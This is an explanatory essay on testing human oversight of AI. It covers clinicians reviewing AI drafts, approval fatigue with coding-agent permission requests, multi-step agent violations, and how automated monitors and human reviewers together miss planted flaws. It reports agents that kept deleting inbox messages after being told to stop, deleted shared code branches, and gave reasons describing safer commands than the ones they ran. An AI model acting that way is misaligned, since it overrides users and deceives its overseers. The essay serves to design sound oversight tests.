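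In simulations that *For the record* reviews, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. The hypothetical hospital allows three minutes for a discharge summary, which may be too little. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians had to edit nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients, and that the drafts did not consistently save time. In the knee study, the AI cut the average reading time from 14 seconds to about 9, probably partly because readers checked less.

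*Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out when a full check is worth the time. A draft contains nine figures that each take three minutes to look up, and an error that escapes costs ten hours. If q is the share of drafts with an error, checking everything pays when:

q × 600 minutes > 27 minutes

Checking drafts is worthwhile when more than 4.5% of them contain an error. In a test with an AI reviewer, one lookup per draft caught 32% of the planted errors, three caught 48%, and nine caught all of them. People may choose their lookups differently, but they also have to choose between doing more lookups and missing more errors. A company that gives overseers time for only three lookups should not claim that they check the whole draft.

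If the error rate is below 4.5%, skipping the full check could be reasonable for a sales report. A fatal dose of morphine is so much worse than losing ten hours that a full check is worthwhile even at a far lower error rate.

### Errors beyond the overseer's knowledge

Some overseers miss an error because they could not have recognised it under any conditions. They may read every line, with all the information on the screen and plenty of time, and still not know that the output is wrong. Larger type, fewer interruptions and a better layout won't help them.

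The dermatology study shows how common this can be. In 44 of the 92 decisions where the assistant was wrong, the physician's first answer had also been wrong, and none of those 44 ended with the right answer. The physicians were not allowed to consult textbooks, and some of their first answers may have been slips, so the share of errors beyond their ability to catch was probably lower than 44 in 92.

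In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), no participant produced a fully secure program, with or without an AI assistant, even though all of them knew the researchers would evaluate security. Most were confident they had succeeded. Programmers who write insecure code without realising it are unlikely to recognise similar flaws in code written by an AI.

To find out whether an overseer missed an error because of a lack of knowledge, testers can make the task as easy as possible. After the main test, they give the overseer the faulty output again with no time limit and every relevant record, say that it contains a serious error, and ask what the error is. If the overseer finds it, the cause of the miss was probably attention, workload or the interface. If several overseers still can't find it, redesigning the screen won't help. The company then has to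 stop claiming that its overseers catch that kind of error, or change something more basic than the screen.

The simplest change is to use the AI for fewer tasks. A hospital could let the model draft summaries for ordinary ward patients but not for patients on chemotherapy, whose doses a general physician may be unable to judge. The hospital loses some of the AI's benefit but no longer depends on a check that doesn't work.

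The hospital could instead send those summaries to people who know more. Expertise helps. The AI misled the knee specialists on an average of 1.6 of the 200 scans, and the doctors without specialist training on 4.5. But even very experienced radiologists left more than half of the wrong mammogram suggestions uncorrected, so the hospital would have to test its experts as well. Experts are also scarce, and a hospital may have bought the AI because it had too few.

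A third possibility is to change the output so that a less expert person can check it. An AI that recommends an unusual drug dose could give the patient's weight, the dosing rule and the calculation, each with a link to its source. A pharmacist could check the steps without knowing the answer in advance. This works only if the person can judge each step. The assertions in the programming experiment were supposed to make code easier to check, but the programmers recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions.

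A computer can check mathematics and some software. An AI writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that every step follows from the ones before. The overseer no longer needs to follow the argument, however long it is, but does need to check that the theorem states what people wanted to know. In Bauer's model of liability, Lean has verified the core argument about how courts' expectations can reinforce themselves. It can't verify whether the assumptions describe real courts, and Bauer lists other results in the paper that are not in Lean. Similarly, a company could prove that a program never deletes a record without authorisation, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as authorisation.

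Most outputs cannot be formally proved correct. For example, nobody can formally state what it means for a discharge summary to describe a patient's illness properly. If none of these changes is possible, the company has no human safeguard against the error.

### Whether clinicians should carry less of the burden

Some scholars conclude that medicine already expects too much of its overseers. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes the argument of W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan. He says regulators and hospitals both leave the last check to individual clinicians, who usually lack the time and expertise to perform it. His example is an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers trained it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the building's equipment and surroundings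 instead of signs of disease. A doctor reviewing one X-ray at a time is unlikely to discover this.

For now, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited roles, with training and support. In the long run, he wants developers to test medical AI for use with minimal clinical oversight, including in places with few specialists, while experts audit random samples of its work.

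Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, add that the current arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that the AI marks as probable cancer. If she accepts the AI's result, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. In most of the experiments, disagreeing with the AI brought participants no extra work or liability, so they may have overridden it more readily than doctors do at work. A realistic test would require participants to document and justify their overrides.

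Defenders of the clinician's role can reply that doctors know things about the patient that the AI doesn't, and that removing the doctor would lose that knowledge. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists read scans better when they had information about the patient's circumstances, whereas AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias.

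Human review can also work well. *For the record* cites a study in which it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, and the knee clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone. An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), found that wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. Hospitals still leave decisions to doctors, even though their colleagues sometimes give them bad advice.

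These replies show that clinicians can be useful, but not that they are a dependable safeguard against every kind of error. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors working with an AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but not demonstrably better than the AI alone. The random-sample audits in Price's long-term proposal would come too late for patients already treated. An AI that works without a clinician's check would need much stronger evidence of reliability.

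His short-term proposal is easier to accept, and a validation test could put it into practice. For each critical class of error, the developer would compare the AI working alone with the AI reviewed by a clinician under a real workload. The clinician would stay responsible for a class of error, such as doses that contradict the chart, if the review prevented enough harm. The developer and the hospital would have to find the other errors themselves, including those that appear when a model that works at one hospital fails at the next.

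## Testing people who supervise agent actions

An AI agent, unlike a discharge summary, keeps changing things while its overseer thinks, so the damage may be done before the overseer notices a mistake. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that people who supervise coding agents have to check both the code and the actions the agent takes while producing it. An engineer who reads every line of the code may still not find out that the agent deleted a database while writing it.

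### Approving, watching and reviewing afterwards

People can approve an agent's action before it happens, watch the agent as it works, or review records afterwards, usually those flagged by an automated monitor. One person may do all three jobs in a day, but each has its own critical task and deadline, so a good test result in one is weak evidence of how well that person would do the others.

| Job | Critical task | What counts as a catch | Latest useful moment |
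|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | Recognise a harmful action and refuse it | The action does not run, and the agent does not cause the same harm another way | Just before the action runs |
| Watching the agent work | Notice that the agent is going wrong and stop it | The agent stops before it does the harm | The last moment at which a stop still works |
| Reviewing flagged records | Recognise a serious incident and get it contained | The reviewer identifies what went wrong, and somebody limits the damage | Depends on the harm |

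The approver has the easiest deadline, because the agent waits for an answer. Someone who watches an agent is in a race, and prevents the harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to work < time from the first visible sign to the harm

Suppose an agent announces that it will clear the customer table and starts 20 seconds later. An engineer who takes 15 seconds to notice and another 10 to decide and press the stop button is five seconds too late, so she has failed even though she recognised the danger. Testers should therefore record when the agent stopped, not when the engineer reacted.

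Sometimes an agent doesn't stop when told to. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of incidents, users could intervene only late or not at all in 54 of 60 cases, and in 17 of 42 the agent continued after they tried to intervene. People probably report such incidents more often than ones they stopped in time, so these figures don't show how often supervision fails, but they are a good reason to test the stop button before participants arrive.

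Someone who reviews records of an agent's actions can't prevent those actions but can often limit the harm. A company can restore a deleted database while it still has a backup, and can change a leaked password before anyone uses it, but it can't recall customer records that an agent has published. The tester should set a deadline for catching each planted error according to the harm, and report "prevented" and "contained" separately. According to Pistillo and colleagues, reviews of flagged transcripts at Anthropic almost always happen within a week. A week may be soon enough to repair a bad code change, but it is far too late for a leak.

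### Approval rates and approval fatigue

People who approve many routine requests in a row may stop paying attention to them, which developers call approval fatigue. The usual evidence is a high approval rate. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

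A high approval rate alone does not show that anyone missed an error. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an engineer who rejects only the dangerous commands approves 99.9% of requests. An engineer who rejects 3% of requests at random approves 97%, but catches only about 3% of the dangerous commands. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, but this figure doesn't measure detection either, because people often reject a plan when they would prefer a different one. It may still mean that users read plans more carefully.

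Anthropic also ran a test with planted errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and nothing dangerous could run. They caught the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could other differences between the testers who got through 50 requests and those who didn't.

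Each person got one planted error, so the study had 1,053 separate trials and errors stayed rare. However, the testers worked in a test environment and had little to lose. Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for them, and it published the result while making an automated alternative the default. An engineer protecting her own company's database would probably do better, but nobody has measured by how much.

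Yan's participants did much better. In a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, people without a software background supervised an agent that proposed 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unwanted actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. They had an advantage over the testers because the unwanted actions were common and the screen described each one in plain language.

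Another group in the study first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received about 11 requests instead of 18, but the share of overreach they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Having fewer requests did not make them more careful, and they approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions the system asked about. The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan recruited some of this group separately.

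Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the people asked to approve each action individually, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but few travellers would mind it. In a validation test, the planted actions should be ones that the person or organisation clearly does not want, so that the miss rate does not include approvals that only reflect different preferences.

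### Errors spread over several steps

An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it would break the user's instruction.

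The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
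| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted result was only 7.9 points better than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People approved seven of 30 violations that depended on a link across several steps with each screen. The information also takes time to read. An engineer who spent 39 seconds on each of 40 requests an hour would spend 26 minutes an hour on approvals.

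Errors of this kind change how a test has to count trials. In the earlier example, the agent copies only some of the customer records to a new table, then deletes the original. The engineer answers three requests, but the sequence is one trial because there is one harm to prevent. She is also not equally likely to catch the error at each request. When the agent makes the copy, the only visible sign may be a condition that leaves some records out.

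Before the test, the testers should decide which step first gives a careful overseer enough evidence to refuse, and which is the last step where refusing still prevents the harm. An engineer who refuses before there is any evidence may have an unrelated reason, such as disliking new tables, so the interviewer has to ask her why. The test also needs harmless sequences that look like the harmful one, such as one in which the agent copies every record. Ordinary requests should come between the steps, as they would at work, because remembering the earlier steps is part of the overseer's task.

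The result also depends on at which step the company asks for approval. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, argues that a reviewer at the end may reject an implausible recommendation but can't detect that the agent left out a data source earlier unless the screen shows it. If approval comes too early, the reviewer has little control over what the agent does next. The paper regards oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm.

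VITAL rates an agent's risk before counting any human review, by multiplying a score for autonomy by factors for reversibility, transparency and effect on patients. One of its examples is an agent that studies who has a disease and how doctors treat it:

8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, or "high"

The factors are illustrative, and a company can set its own. Human review then counts as a control, which the company has to validate as part of the workflow. In this example, people approve the research question, the definition of the patient group, the analysis plan and the final report. But the tests that Burugupalli and colleagues list for this example concern the agent, such as whether it chooses the right statistics or handles missing data. None measures how often people approve a flawed plan. A company could measure this by planting a flaw before each approval and recording at which approval, if any,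 someone catches it.

### Recorded sessions and live agents

An agent may try something else when a command is refused, so two engineers who start with the same session can soon be supervising different ones. Suppose the first engineer immediately approves a command that wrongly deletes records. The second refuses it, refuses two further attempts, and approves a fourth that is inside a script. Counted by command, the first engineer caught none out of one error and the second caught three out of four, but the records are deleted in both cases. Testers should therefore score the whole episode by whether the records survived, and use the separate decisions to find out what went wrong.

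A recorded session avoids this problem because everyone sees the same events, so testers can treat it much like a finished output. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used finished runs of an agent that answers questions by operating a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They judged half the answers with the ordinary screen and half with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and every participant used both screens.

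People who recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new screen, down from 271. But judging from the published averages, participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either screen, and their confidence in those mistaken judgements rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new one. In an earlier study of other designs, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

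A recording can't show whether the overseer would have stopped the agent in time, or what would have happened next. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised a web agent by watching recordings. They could pause a recording to look around the page, whereas a live agent would have kept going. Supervision made them less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but they also concentrated on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

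Participants can refuse, stop and redirect a live agent running in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the real systems. But the agent may never make the error the testers want to study, or may make it with only some participants.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) combined the two methods. Each of 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent they could question and correct, but the researchers controlled whether its first solution contained a defect. Two of the six first solutions contained a defect that the provided checks did not catch. The participants knew those checks covered only basic functions.

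They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The researchers traced where the checking had broken down:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
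| Fixed it | 26, plus two by other routes |

More participants failed at choosing what to check than at any other step. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Telling these participants to check more would probably have helped little, since nearly all of them were already checking. Showing them which requirements the passing checks had not covered might help more, though Dissanayake and colleagues did not test that.

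Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so the difference is uncertain. Still, testers should avoid planting every hidden defect right after an obvious failure.

Recordings work for testing people who review flagged records, because those reviewers read finished transcripts as part of their job. Testing people who watch an agent as it acts requires a live agent, or at least one that doesn't pause. For people who approve actions, a good compromise is to use a live agent for the routine work and a prepared script for the planted errors, with a different continuation for each answer the overseer might give.

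### A test for the coding agent

The software company from the earlier example claims that the engineer on duty will recognise and refuse any command that would destroy production data without authorisation. To test this, it recruits 30 engineers who have approved the agent's commands for months and did not help design the agent or the test. Each works two four-hour sessions on different days, reviewing the usual 40 requests an hour, or 320 in total. The requests act on a copy of the database filled with invented customers.

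About once an hour, the test software replaces the agent's next request with a planted error. Each engineer meets two from each of four classes:

| Class | Planted error | What counts as a catch | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Clears "old test data" from production | Refuses the command | The same command, aimed at the test copy |
| Too broad | Leaves out the condition that limits a deletion to test records | Refuses it or restores the condition | The deletion with its condition |
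| Several steps | Copies some records, redirects the application, deletes the original table | Refuses by the third step because records are missing | The same steps with every record copied |
| Second attempt | Proposes a blatant deletion and, if refused, hides it in a script | Refuses both | A script that only counts records |

The company can base variants on published incidents as well as its own. Anthropic describes an agent that deleted shared branches of code after a vague request to clean up old ones, and another that was told "cancel my job" and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) lists misrepresentation among the failures that users report. So in half of the variants, the agent's stated reason should describe a safer command than the one it proposes.

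Requests arrive at 40 an hour, which gives the engineer an average of 90 seconds for each, but no single request has a time limit. If she is slow, the queue grows and the agent waits, so a late answer only causes a delay. If the company's real system runs a command after two minutes without an answer, the test should do the same. At least half of the planted errors should come after the fiftieth request of a session, when Anthropic's testers performed worst.

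At the end of each episode, the testers compare the database with what it should contain. If the records are intact and the engineer can explain the danger, she caught the error. If she refused for an unrelated reason, such as the time of day, it counts as a miss because the next engineer may not share her reason. If she approved the command but cancelled it in time, it counts as a close call. Apart from the routine requests, each engineer also sees 16 of the harmless counterparts, which gives 480 decisions for the false rejection rate.

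Each class has 60 trials. The company writes 30 variants per class and shows each to two engineers, so that no single command has much influence on the result. With correlations of 0.1 for the same engineer and 0.2 for the same variant, the 60 trials are worth:

60 ÷ (1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = about 46 independent trials

The test is just large enough to rule out a 10% miss rate if the engineers miss no more than one error in the class. Ruling out 5% with one miss would take about twice as many engineers and variants. The sessions already use 240 hours of staff time, and errors are probably far more common in them than in real work, so the company would still have to plant a few errors in live work. It might well decide that a one-in-ten chance of losing its customer records is too high in any case, and remove the agent's permission to delete them.

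### Whether people can stay in the loop

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the way companies now build and use agents drives people out of oversight. They say users must complete a task while supervising an agent that produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Most requests are harmless, so users approve them by habit, lose track of what the agent is doing and get less practice at the work itself. They are then least able to step in when they most need to. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from users' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues want better support for overseers, not an end to oversight.

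Review can be selective, and nobody could read everything anyway. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need at least 3,500 years to read the output of about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours on a single mathematical problem. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model checks risky actions and blocks those that look dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide instead. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses this mode for all his own coding but reviews by hand anything that affects other teams.

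Some evidence suggests that auto mode works better than asking people to approve every action. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the sessions. In an earlier evaluation, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic said then that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

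Selective review is more realistic, but a person who sees only what the monitor passes on cannot catch what it misses. The study by Hossain and colleagues left out such misses, because its volunteers always saw correct information about the agent's earlier steps. The monitor meant to supply that information detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. Testing the person alone would therefore overstate how many dangerous actions the company stops.

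### Testing the monitor and the reviewer together

In a November 2026 report, Apollo Research proposes two measures for the whole oversight chain. The first is the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. The second is the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. Airports and clinical laboratories already run tests that use the first kind of measure.

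The report uses the companies' own reports to estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity inside the leading AI companies. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. IT Brief UK reports that about 1,000 of them triggered alerts that went to people for review, which is between 0.001% and 0.01% of sessions. Many of those alerts came from the company's deliberate tests. Anthropic's figures imply an even smaller share. Its monitors flag 100,000 transcripts each week, or one or two in every thousand, which puts the total at 50 to 100 million. Its staff read about 50 of that total.

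These percentages cover dedicated safety review and exclude engineers' checks of their own agents' work. A small share is not necessarily a failure, since most of the activity is presumably harmless, but the right 50 transcripts need to reach a person. Further AI models filter and summarise the flags, and only one in 2,000 reaches a person, so the filter influences the result more than the reviewers do.

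The second measure would have shown a delay in an incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. The company's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. A test that ended when the reviewer recognised the problem would have recorded a success in less than 20 minutes, although the agent could have kept working for nearly three hours.

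Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable test of the human reviewers behind these monitors, though Apollo has tested the monitors themselves at Anthropic and OpenAI. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summaries and human review. OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers covered people who approve commands as they arise, not staff who investigate flagged transcripts.

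A company can't simply test each part of the chain and assume that good parts make a good whole. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of planted flaws, a filter passes 80% of those to a person, the person recognises 90% of what arrives, and the company then acts in time in 80% of cases:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.52

Almost half of the flaws cause harm even though no part of the chain performs badly. The multiplication also assumes that the parts fail independently, and Anthropic's study suggests that they don't. Its testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (15%) but only six of the 116 that it allowed (5%), so they were least useful where the monitor had failed. The testers decided without seeing a monitor's verdict, and reviewers who know that a monitor has already approved something might look even less closely.

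The company should therefore plant most of its flaws at the start of the chain, in the agents' ordinary activity, including activity that the monitors don't cover. It should put a few directly into the reviewers' queue, so that it can tell whether the monitor, the filter or the reviewer let a flaw through. It also needs to give reviewers some transcripts that no monitor flagged, or they can't catch what the monitors miss. As with other tests in live work, the company has to block every planted flaw from reaching the real code.

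If five of the 50 transcripts reviewed each week had planted flaws, the company would need 12 weeks to collect the 59 trials that could rule out a 5% miss rate among reviewers. During that time, the reviewers would read a tenth fewer real transcripts unless the company paid for extra hours.

The test should also include a day with far more flags than usual. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that reviewers who clear 50 flags a week would need years to get through an incident with 5,000, although they could presumably work faster in an emergency. The company could release several hundred planted flags at once and measure how long it takes somebody to stop the agent in response to the most dangerous one.
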